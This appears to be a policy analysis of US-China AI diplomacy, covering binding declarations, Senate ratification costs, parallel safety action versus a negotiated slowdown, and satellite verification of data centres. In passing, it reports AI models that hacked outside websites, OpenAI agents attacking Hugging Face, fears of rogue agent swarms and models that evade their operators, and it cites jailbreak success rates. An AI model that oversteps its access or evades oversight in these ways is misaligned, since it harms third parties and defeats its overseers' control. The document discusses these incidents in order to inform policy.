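A government can bind itself legally through a public statement alone, as France did over its nuclear tests, but this is rare. In 1973, Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to rule against France's tests in the Pacific. While the case was pending, France's president and several of his ministers said publicly that the tests planned for 1974 would be the last in the atmosphere. The court held in December 1974 that these statements bound France, even though France had received nothing in return and no other government had accepted its promise. That left the court nothing to decide. It added that judges should interpret such statements narrowly.

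In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drew up guiding principles from this and later cases. A declaration creates a duty only if a government makes it publicly, in clear and specific terms, and intends to be bound. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can always make one, while other officials need authority over the subject. A government may not withdraw a declaration arbitrarily. Whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends partly on how far others have relied on the declaration and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

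Most political pledges fail these tests, often by design. "It is the policy of the United States that human beings make every decision to use nuclear weapons" describes what the government does now, while "The United States undertakes never to let a machine make that decision" would come much closer to a legal promise. Courts also consider the setting. In a 1986 border case, judges refused to treat a remark by Mali's president as binding, partly because Mali and Burkina Faso could have signed an ordinary agreement. The United States and China could also sign one, so a court would probably read their parallel declarations as political.

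A dispute over a broken promise is unlikely to reach a court, because neither country accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Whether the promise is legally binding or only political therefore makes less practical difference abroad than in the United States, where a treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator takes part and a declaration needs none.

### What does a president pay for those votes?

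Kreps and colleagues used a formal model and case studies to explain why some presidents pay more than others. Suppose a country spends a share m of its resources on its military and its rival spends n. In the model, a politician values the result at

(1 − m) + g × m/(m + n).

Here 1 − m is what remains for other purposes, m/(m + n) is the country's share of whatever the two are competing for, and g is how much the politician cares about that share. Hawks have a high g and doves a low one. Suppose both countries spend 25% and a treaty would cut each to 15%. The results below use illustrative values of g, 1 for a hawk and 0.64 for a dove.

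| | Neither side cuts | Only the home country cuts | Both cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 1.25 | 1.225 | 1.35 |
| Dove | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.17 |

A dovish president gains from a treaty even if the rival cheats, and so might sign one while expecting it to. A hawkish president gains only if the rival complies, so a senator who knows less than the president about the rival can trust a hawk's signature more.

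A dovish president can get around this by winning over a hawkish senator who understands the subject and whom colleagues follow. In return, the president usually agrees to more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can believe the endorsement even if they know the president bargained for it, because a well-informed hawk would have demanded far more to support an unsafe treaty. Kreps and colleagues call these extra concessions the "ratification premium". In their view, Hubert Humphrey could have gone to China if he had beaten Richard Nixon in 1968, but he would have had to concede more.

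Carter tried to win Senate support for the second SALT treaty by offering more defence spending. He wanted the defence budget to grow by 3% after inflation, and Senator Sam Nunn and two colleagues asked for at least 4% or 5%. Carter offered about 4% in December 1979, but he gave up on the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. In 2010 the Senate approved Obama's New START treaty by 71 votes to 26 after he promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons facilities and forces. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had courted most, still refused to support it. The Senate had approved George W. Bush's fairly similar treaty with Russia, signed in 2002, with no votes against and hardly any concessions.

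These presidents were dealing with Moscow over nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty with China could require larger concessions at home. Kreps and colleagues point out that few interest groups concern themselves with arms control, while trade draws in many lobbies that each want something. AI is closer to trade in this respect. Hawks would also probably ask for tighter chip controls in return for their support. Moscow did not object when Carter and Obama promised more defence spending, but chip controls are among Beijing's main grievances, so tightening them to win the Senate's consent might lead China to reject the treaty.

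### Who attacks a deal with China?

On 23 September 2026, the day before Trump received Xi at the White House, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer said that Trump was "handing China the technology it needs to win the AI race", according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The same day, 17 senators asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement on developing, testing and using frontier AI, with "technological verification" of its terms, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. The senators, all Democrats, also asked him to consider a mutual pause in developing advanced systems, as IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported.

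A government can deny a rival chips and still bargain with it over safety. Hostility in Congress is much stronger on chips than on safety talks. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–0 for a bill to require location tracking on advanced chips. Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version. Another Republican, Pete Ricketts, joined Schumer and others on a bill to press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Republican leaders agreed to attach both bills to the annual defence bill, over objections from most of the big technology companies.

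Trump's own party has given him considerable freedom. His administration loosened some chip controls and in May licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, yet those who accused him personally of weakness in the week of the summit were mainly Democrats. A White House spokesman replied that the same Democrats had stood by while the Biden administration let critical technologies go overseas. Republicans who disagreed with Trump on chips had put their objections into legislation, which is less confrontational but could constrain him more. Senators were also divided over trade, religious freedom and the alleged repression of Beijing's critics abroad, according to IANS's *Trump-Xi summit triggers US Senate clash* (2026).

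Conservative doubts about an AI agreement mostly concern whether China would keep it. Harding (2026), in the Heritage Foundation brief *Xi Comes to Washington*, advises officials to be sceptical of guardrails that nobody can enforce or verify. He also opposes any bargain that would weaken controls on advanced chips. His first objection applies more to parallel declarations than to a treaty with inspections, so on that point the declarations are easier to attack.

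The idea of an AI race makes restraint harder to defend. If the country that gets there first wins everything, a month spent on testing seems to help the other side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) finds this argument in both governments and companies. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and OpenAI told American officials that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri replies that leads in AI are too short-lived to be worth the risk, noting that the gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He may be right about the gap and still persuade no one, since a politician can read the same figures as a reason to speed up. He also argues that the race leaves international coordination with little beyond toothless declarations of principle, which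 fairly describes most of what Washington and Beijing have published so far.

### Would voters punish restraint?

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the old saying that only Nixon could go to China. In one experiment, which Mattes and Weeks (2018) also described for general readers, a representative sample of 1,200 Americans read a scenario set in 2027 about an imaginary President Richards. Relations with China were very tense, and the two countries were competing in the Arctic. Some respondents read that Richards was a hawk and others that he was a dove. He then either withdrew troops and cancelled exercises in the Arctic or left things as they were.

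The conciliatory gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and by 12 for a hawk, compared with a president of the same type who did nothing. The respondents then learned how China had reacted. If it had taken advantage of the United States, both kinds of president lost support, the dove more than the hawk. If it had responded in a friendly way, the hawk ended up more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove was still less popular. Respondents were more likely to believe that conciliation served the national interest when a hawk proposed it, and they also saw a hawk who made peace as a moderate.

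The experiment is relevant because Richards acted alone, as a government does when it takes a reciprocal unilateral measure. It does not show whether a mutual deal would have been more popular, because participants did not read about one. Troop withdrawals are also a more visible sacrifice than a rule on testing software, so 35 points is probably too high for most AI measures.

Whether Trump would have the hawk's advantage is uncertain. In 2018 Mattes and Weeks thought his reputation would help him in talks with North Korea, but Kreps and colleagues were sceptical. Since then he has imposed high tariffs on China, but he has also allowed chip sales and spoken warmly of Xi. Democrats who call him soft are trying to take the advantage away.

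A hawk's reputation also has a drawback abroad. In two experiments in 2021, about 4,600 Americans read that a Russian leader had closed either one or most of his Arctic bases. When the United States was stronger in the Arctic and Russia closed only one base, about 30% wanted to close American bases in return if the leader was a hawk, compared with about 46% if he was a dove. When Russia was stronger, fewer than about one in five wanted to reciprocate, whatever the leader's reputation. If Chinese officials think the same way, they may distrust an American offer because a hawk made it. This is a guess, since the experiments included only Americans.

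Ordinary polls are more encouraging. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 33% of Americans called China an enemy, down from 42% a year earlier. That summer, 53% told the Chicago Council on Global Affairs that they favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China, up from 40% in 2024. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted rules on AI safety even if the rules slowed development. None of these questions mentioned an AI agreement with China, and support for one could fall if a well-known senator called it a giveaway.

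Public opinion may not decide whether a treaty is ratified. Just before the Senate voted on New START, most Americans in a Pew survey supported the treaty, but 83% had heard little or nothing about it. Obama still had to make concessions to win votes in the Senate.

### What does Xi risk?

Xi does not face competitive elections, but a Chinese leader can still be hurt politically by appearing to yield to Washington. In April 1999, Premier Zhu Rongji travelled to Washington and offered large trade concessions to bring China into the World Trade Organization. President Clinton turned him down, and American officials published a list of what Zhu had offered. Critics in China accused Zhu of selling out the country. The two governments reached an agreement that November, but the episode gives Chinese negotiators good reason to fear that American officials will disclose what they say in private.

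Fear of reversal makes this worse. In *Toward A 'Reassurance Spiral' in US-China Relations*, a brief for the Toda Peace Institute, Freeman (2025) notes that Trump changes course quickly and has the power to do so. If Xi accepted an agreement and Washington then failed to carry it out, he could look fooled. According to press reports that Harding cites, China hesitated over its Boeing order in July 2026 because it did not want to depend on support that the United States could later restrict. Freeman adds that Xi has known Trump since Trump's first term and may now think it normal for a negotiation to go off course and come back.

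Disputes over Taiwan can stop talks on unrelated subjects, as they did with arms control in 2024. China often cuts military hotlines first when it is angry. In September 2026 the White House was still reviewing an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion. If Trump approved it, Xi might find it awkward to send officials to an AI meeting the next week. Beijing has also condemned the chip-control bills in Congress as a threat to the world's semiconductor supply. If it signed a joint text on AI safety while those controls tightened, people in China could see that as accepting them.

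Formal agreements threaten a government's secrecy mainly when they require inspection or disclosure. China's leaders prefer not to reveal how their forces are developing, and Xi's purges of senior officers have probably made them less willing to do so. They could promise that humans will control nuclear weapons without revealing anything, but they would have to reveal a great deal to show that a command centre has no AI in it.

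### Freeman's cost tables

Freeman rated 16 possible steps by the burden each would place on the government that took it. She gives a reason for every rating but no formula, so the ratings are one scholar's informed judgement from June 2025. The steps most relevant to AI and military risk are below.

| Step | Who takes it | Cost | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold more meetings of leaders, officials and officers | United States | Low | After years of a hard line on China, talks cost less politically |
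| Reinforce rules for encounters at sea and in the air | United States | Low | The rules already exist |
| Declare that it does not seek regime change | United States | Moderate | Americans have little appetite for intervention |
| Seek an agreement on military uses of AI | United States | High | It could look like a retreat on export controls and softness towards Xi |
| Hold strategic stability talks | United States | High | China might want a change in policy on Taiwan |
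| Show willingness to use military hotlines | China | Low | It has reopened them before to improve relations |
| Hold talks on guidelines for military AI | China | Low | It has experience with AI rules and international support for talks |
| Reveal more about military advances | China | High | It would go against a general preference for secrecy |
| Hold strategic stability talks | China | High | It could look like a one-sided concession |

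The two AI ratings differ partly because the steps are worded differently. Washington's step is to seek an agreement, while Beijing's is to hold talks, which almost any government would find politically easier. In explaining the American rating, Freeman also assumes that an AI agreement would reverse the chip controls. It need not, since the presidents could promise that a human will approve every nuclear launch and leave export licences unchanged.

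Events since then suggest that talks, at least, were politically easier for Washington than a "high" rating implies. Trump accepted a government dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents in 2026, and the fiercest criticism he faced that week was about chips. Nobody has tested Freeman's rating for a formal agreement, because the two governments have not tried to write one.

Freeman observes that most of the lower-cost steps need little more than a statement by a leader. Their cost is low partly because governments give up so little by taking them, which also makes them poor costly signals. A step can be high in cost even when a government can take it alone. Freeman gives that rating to China publishing more about its weapons, which it could do without consulting anyone.

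Which government moves first also matters at home. Freeman expects China to prefer that the United States do so, because in past crises it has usually reacted to American initiatives. A Chinese leader who answers an American step can present it at home as a success. The American president would have to defend a concession that had not yet brought anything in return, which is roughly President Richards's position.

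### Are informal commitments really cheaper?

One-sided restraint can draw more criticism than a mutual deal. In April 1978 Carter postponed production of the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast. He said his final decision would depend partly on Soviet restraint, and critics in both parties accused him of giving away a bargaining chip. Ronald Reagan's treaty to eliminate intermediate-range missiles committed the United States to destroy hundreds of weapons, but the Senate approved it 93 to 5. Reagan was a hawk, and he could point to Soviet cuts that inspectors would check.

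George H. W. Bush, by contrast, met little resistance when he gave up thousands of tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, before Moscow had promised anything. He too was a Republican with a strong record on defence, and the United States no longer had much use for the weapons. The leader's reputation and the value of what he gives up seem to matter at least as much as the legal form.

A president who chooses an informal political agreement can still face a fight in Congress. Obama's nuclear deal with Iran was informal, and it led to one of the hardest foreign policy battles of his presidency. In March 2015, Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders, warning that the next president could cancel the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018, less than three years after it was reached.

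A treaty gives less protection than this comparison suggests. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 by 88 votes to 2, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 without asking the Senate. Trump withdrew from Reagan's Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in the same way in 2019. Both treaties had lasted about 30 years, but presidents tend to seek treaties when support is already broad, so these agreements might have lasted fairly long even if they had not been treaties.

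For Beijing, informal arrangements more reliably reduce the political risk at home. If Washington dropped its parallel declaration, Xi could keep his own and say that China's policy had never depended on the Americans. He would find that harder to say about a joint text that Chinese newspapers had celebrated as his achievement.

The US government can make a declaration without a Senate vote, but it would still face a political argument at home, and the declaration could lapse when Trump's term ends in January 2029. Congress could make it last longer by writing it into US law, which takes ordinary majorities in both houses and usually 60 senators to end debate, fewer than the 67 that a treaty may need. China would have no part in drafting that law, and a later Congress could repeal it.

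## Should the two governments aim for parallel action or a negotiated agreement?

A treaty that may need 67 Senate votes is worth seeking only if it would achieve something that each country's own laws cannot. Analysts disagree about whether an AI safety treaty would. Some expect Washington and Beijing to take most of the necessary precautions for their own protection, and want talks only to help them do it better. Others think both governments will avoid the most important measures, above all slowing development, until they can agree to take them together.

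### Safety for one's own sake

Sheehan (2026) calls parallel action "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*. Each government would act for its own security, "regardless of what the other does", and the most important decisions would be domestic. Talks would help engineers in both countries build safer models and show each government what precautions the other was taking.

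The engineers could compare ways of testing whether a model can devise a new pathogen or evade its operators. This is delicate because a test for a dangerous ability may also help someone develop that ability. Sheehan suggests that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it.

Let A be the harm Washington expects from accidents with Chinese AI, and C the harm it expects from Chinese AI that works as Beijing intends. Taken literally, those percentages mean that sharing the technique removes 0.25A and adds 0.02C, so sharing is worthwhile as long as C is less than 12.5 times A. An official who thinks the two harms are about equal would share the technique, while one who thinks C is 20 times A would keep it secret, even if they agreed on what the technique did.

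Talks can also keep each side from assuming the worst. The Americans should not simply believe a Chinese official who says that his government takes some risk "very seriously", but Sheehan thinks they can usually tell from a long technical conversation whether anyone has worked on the problem. This is a reasonable test of competence, though a government can understand a danger and accept it anyway. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its secret biological weapons programme with scientists who understood germs very well. Talks may also confirm the worst assumption, for instance if one side's experts cannot explain how they test for loss of control. The Chinese side will learn little if Washington keeps its own testing framework secret.

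Sheehan thinks American officials should walk away if China offers more safety work only in exchange for looser chip controls. He expects a government that does safety work as a concession to do it badly, because the work needs sustained effort. China's 1994 promise on missile exports supports his view. China made the promise to get sanctions lifted, but components and technology continued to reach Pakistan and Iran. China's soybean purchases under the trade truce are evidence against his view, but purchases are easier to check than the care taken in testing, because a laboratory can run every required test without looking very hard for problems.

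### Exchange without negotiation

MacCarthy and Schonander want even less from the talks. They argue that the governments should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". They propose that specialists from government agencies meet regularly, compare how they test and secure models, and contact each other between meetings if something urgent happens. Red lines and limits on releases might follow once the two sides have rebuilt some trust.

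They contrast this with two more ambitious proposals. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on issues like AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought Triolo's plan was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase of talks. By late September the governments had agreed on a channel for incidents, but not on red lines.

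The quality of such an exchange depends on who attends. At Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards trade. The US Treasury and China's commerce ministry oversee the present dialogue, so it is likely to drift the same way unless both bring engineers.

In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Christina Knight and Scott Singer (2026) propose that American and Chinese engineers share how to look for dangers but not what they find. They could discuss, for example, how to run a laboratory study of whether a model helps novices make dangerous compounds, using harmless substitutes, without revealing how the testers got the model to help. The United States has a direct interest in better Chinese safeguards. Common methods of bypassing a model's safety controls produced harmful responses from DeepSeek's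 models 94% of the time, against 8% for comparable American systems.

Knight and Singer cite gene editing as a precedent. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an outcry abroad, China punished him and tightened its rules, without receiving anything in return. But this was an easy case, because China gave up no obvious military or commercial advantage by banning the practice.

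In *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) cite a Cold War precedent that fits their proposal less well. They point out that American and Soviet experts worked together on satellite monitoring, on-site inspection and the exchange of missile data, so enemies can evidently cooperate on sensitive technology. But those experts were working out how to verify arms control, so their work served the kind of negotiation that MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep out of the AI talks.

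In both versions of parallel action, as in GRIT, neither government waits for the other before it acts. But a GRIT initiative is meant to prompt reciprocation, and the riskier steps depend on it. No step in Sheehan's proposal or in MacCarthy and Schonander's depends on reciprocation. This protects safety measures from diplomatic disputes, but it provides no way to move from measures that require little sacrifice to ones that require more.

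### The case for agreeing to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They were mainly concerned that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, so progress might become too fast for anyone to control. According to the text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for the slowdown itself or specify what China should do.

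As the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests, each company or country would gain by defecting. Parallel action therefore fails where restraint requires a large sacrifice.

The events of 2026 give this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside websites. They paused training on their new models but largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had kept Anthropic's models off the market for several weeks, and that American officials had also forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. None of these delays depended on a promise from China. Companies and governments will apparently accept delays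 of some weeks on their own, though none has volunteered for a delay of a year.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a longer slowdown in three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the pace of development. Finally, those governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects a complete pause and describes the third step as coordination with China while keeping export controls in place.

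According to the journalist Alex Shultz (2026), a critic of the plan, Amodei also wants any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead. Shultz quotes the passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

That limit matters because Amodei thinks greatly reducing the danger would take an extra year or two. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones and a year away from a critical level of capability. The Chinese companies then have 18 months of work left at the normal American pace. How long the Americans can delay without falling behind depends on how fast the Chinese companies move.

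| Chinese pace, compared with the normal American pace | When China reaches the critical level | Longest possible American delay |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarters | 24 months | 12 months |
| Half | 36 months | 24 months |

On these invented figures, a delay of one to two years requires China to slow by between a quarter and a half. Beijing could agree to that slowdown, or chip controls might force it. The plan therefore depends on the controls, which are the part Beijing dislikes most. The Americans may be able to wait longer than the table shows. If Chinese companies advance partly by copying American models, as Washington alleges and Beijing denies, a slower American industry would slow them too.

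Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. This is close to the bargaining that Sheehan rules out. The 2025 trade conflict led only to a deal to suspend each side's new restrictions, and a fight over throttling could end the same way, with both countries' AI industries going as fast as before.

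The Center for American Progress made a milder proposal before the September talks, recommending five outcomes that included a hotline, a working group on pacing and a joint presidential statement on loss of control. It also wanted both governments to declare that research on getting AI systems to do what their developers intend, known as alignment, should be public. Washington and Beijing agreed on a channel and further talks, but not on the rest.

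The research proposal hardly needs Chinese agreement. The Center for American Progress argues that the United States might gain by publishing its safety methods even if China published nothing, since Chinese companies could build those methods into open models used worldwide. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with American regulation may be better than starting with an international deal.

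The proposals ask very different things of China.

| Proposal | What China would have to do |
|---|---|
| Sheehan | Make its own models safer for its own reasons, and expect no chips in return |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | Send technical experts and share methods; it could keep its models open |
| IFP | Help write guidelines and prepare to verify them |
| Center for American Progress | Use a hotline, help define a "genuine security threat", discuss pacing and publish safety research |
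| Amodei | Coordinate on safety, with verification, while American chip controls stay in place |
| Goldstein and Salib | Accept a mutual limit on pace, under threat of throttling |

The phrase "genuine security threat" comes from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the September talks. CCTV wanted the two sides to separate such threats from mere technological competition, and wanted Washington to show first that its rules applied to American companies. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has largely met the second condition, since it has held back American models while leaving Chinese open ones alone. The first condition is harder to meet because a model that can do AI research speeds up development, which may make it a security threat and also makes it competitively valuable.

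A student prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), also makes an argument about timing. It estimates that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, most of them with close ties to their governments. Rules agreed now could reach them all, whereas tariffs came too late to control thousands of exporters. The essay proposes three red lines that developers would test models against before release: AI systems must not improve themselves without human approval, help to design weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks autonomously. The small number of companies makes negotiation easier, but it will not help with open models that thousands of users have already downloaded.

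### What Chinese experts want

Chinese critics of Amodei focused on his pairing of cooperation with chip controls. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's help in pacing AI while trying to widen the American lead. Rivals often compete in one area and cooperate in another, but here both concern the speed of AI development, so China would be helping to keep itself behind. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Anthropic also wanted protection from cheaper Chinese models. That may well be true, but Amodei's warning could still be correct.

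Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry had called Amodei's essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". However, the ministry may not have been responding to Amodei. Global Times mentions a ministry statement, issued several days before the essay, about American accusations that Chinese companies copy American models.

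Chinese scholars were more conciliatory in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of papers for a Tsinghua research centre. Xiao recommends expert talks, channels for reporting major incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. She also asks Washington to stop treating China only as a rival. She does not suggest that either country slow down.

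Her colleague Sun Chenghao would build on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. Sun advises the two governments to deepen the principles they already share before moving on to substantive military talks. They could invite Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle, and later extend it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic. Experts could instead examine how a weapon is deployed and used, identify the risks at each step, and look for red lines that both sides would accept. This gradual approach leads towards negotiated commitments.

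Qi Haotian, in the same collection, is more pessimistic about military AI. He writes that neither side is likely to "make concessions on its own initiative". If he is right, GRIT would fail at the first step in that field. Yet Qi also describes limits that each country has set for itself. A Pentagon directive, for example, requires human judgment over the use of force and a senior review of some autonomous weapons. Such rules probably survive because commanders do not want weapons they cannot control, but they would be far less willing to give up a weapon that worked.

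In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao calls the lack of trust the core constraint on cooperation and says that AI makes trust "essential for stability", while Sheehan considers trust unrealistic and unnecessary. They seem to have different situations in mind. A government can test its own models without trusting anyone. But if an American AI agent malfunctioned and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing would have little time to decide whether this was an attack, and would have to judge whether the American official on the phone was telling the truth.

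Xiao suggests that the two countries practise for such failures in joint or parallel exercises. The Center for American Progress suggests that American officials brief their Chinese counterparts on the recent incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Neither step would create much trust, but a Chinese official who had seen how one accident happened would have some reason to believe that the next incident was also an accident.

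### Would Beijing exploit any restraint?

Some Americans reject both routes because they think China would use any American restraint to get ahead. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell the president that America "must win the AI war". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who opposed safety regulation, arguing that a Chinese victory was the greatest risk of all. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress reports, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

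There is some historical reason for suspicion. The Soviet Union broke the ban on biological weapons almost as soon as it had signed it, and American officials accused China of breaking its 2015 promise on commercial hacking. Those cases show the danger of relying on another government's promise, but parallel action does not rely on one. If testing stops an American company from releasing a model that could shut down American hospitals, China gains only the time the testing takes.

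The objection is much stronger against a long slowdown by one side, but it is also a reason to make that slowdown mutual, unless a mutual slowdown could never be verified. A Chinese official could use Bessent's reasoning too, and say that China cannot pause because the Americans won't.

Amodei shares the sceptics' fear of a Chinese lead, and Anthropic has argued that democracies should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Unlike the sceptics, who would keep all of the American lead, he proposes using part of it to allow more time for safety.

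### Who would be harmed by an accident?

The underlying disagreement is over whether a country that takes the main risks to get ahead harms itself or mostly benefits. Sheehan's approach is enough when a precaution, such as a month of testing, prevents enough damage at home to outweigh the competitive disadvantage it creates.

Damage that spreads abroad can make an agreement necessary. Suppose a precaution makes a country lose 4 points of competitive advantage but prevents an accident that would do 6 points of damage, half of it in the rival country. A government that acts alone loses 4 points and avoids only 3 points of damage at home, so it is better off taking the risk. If both governments act, each loses 4 points and avoids 6, because it also escapes half the damage from the other's accident. If all the damage fell at home, either government would take the precaution without an agreement.

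Shared risk is a familiar argument for cooperation. In a reply to Amodei, the Toda Peace Institute points out that neither a biological weapon nor a failure to control AI would stop at the borders of a coalition of democracies. That gives every country a reason to want the others to be careful, but it also weakens each country's reason to be careful alone, because its rival gets part of the benefit.

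The Center for American Progress thinks the Chinese Communist Party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which it believes it can control, than about an American company rushing out a dangerous model. If so, self-interest would lead China to want American restraint without offering much of its own, and only a negotiated agreement would make American restraint conditional on Chinese restraint.

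People also disagree about how large the damage would be. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. A leader who believed this would accept a considerable delay even if half the damage fell abroad, while one who expected such systems to stay under control would mainly see the advantage of having them first. The incidents of 2026 have moved many AI executives towards the first view, but Bessent was not persuaded that the United States could pause.

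The two governments can begin before they settle this question. Domestic testing, technical exchange and the verification work that IFP recommends would be useful under either approach. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may prove insufficient and that the governments would then have to adapt quickly. That would be very hard if nobody had already worked out how to check whether either side had slowed down.

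## Which AI measures could the other side see and answer?

Whether one government could tell that the other had slowed its AI work depends on what had stopped. If a company switches off a data centre, the rooftop cooling fans stop turning, and a satellite can photograph them. But nothing changes on the outside if the company keeps the data centre running and only stops using its newest model for research.

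A reciprocal measure must be visible to the other side, and it should involve a large enough sacrifice to deter a government that means to exploit its rival. The rival must also have something comparable to offer in return. The side that moves first must be able to bear the loss if no answer comes, as Osgood insisted, and to reverse the step later. These requirements conflict. Publishing a test report is safe because it sacrifices little, but a hostile government could publish one too. Selling a rival a million advanced chips would be hard to fake, but the seller could never get them back.

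### What can each side see from outside?

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which give off a lot of heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how much this helps an inspector find sites using only satellite images. A site with the computing performance of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A site equivalent to 1,000 H100s has chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and one equivalent to 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

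A site too small for satellites to pick out could still train a large model, but slowly. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips need about 290 days to complete the 10²⁶ operations that California's law uses as its threshold, while 100,000 chips need about 29 days.

Deliberate concealment makes larger sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to hide. The research group Epoch AI located the buildings that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Epoch looked only for large sites, and intelligence agencies presumably know more. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million chips may remain unaccounted for.

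Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, thought that rivals could probably see much of each other's AI projects as long as training needed many thousands of chips, but warned that this could change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts and that chips' performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year. At that rate, the same computing power would need 10 megawatts in about five and a half years. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs.

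Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows what outsiders can establish today. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. Water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured traces of moving fans indicated that buildings were in use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate that 81,000 H100-equivalents were operating, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. At the speed assumed above, the whole campus could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 36 days, or 20 to 80 days across that range. The images cannot show whether the campus is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

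Satellites can track a data centre's construction better than its use, because the exterior of a finished building changes little whatever its owner does inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, whose builder announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Satellite images from that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines at a site where xAI had been offered permits for 15, and the company began removing the extra turbines after complaints. A government that broke a promise not to enlarge a known site could therefore expect to be discovered within months.

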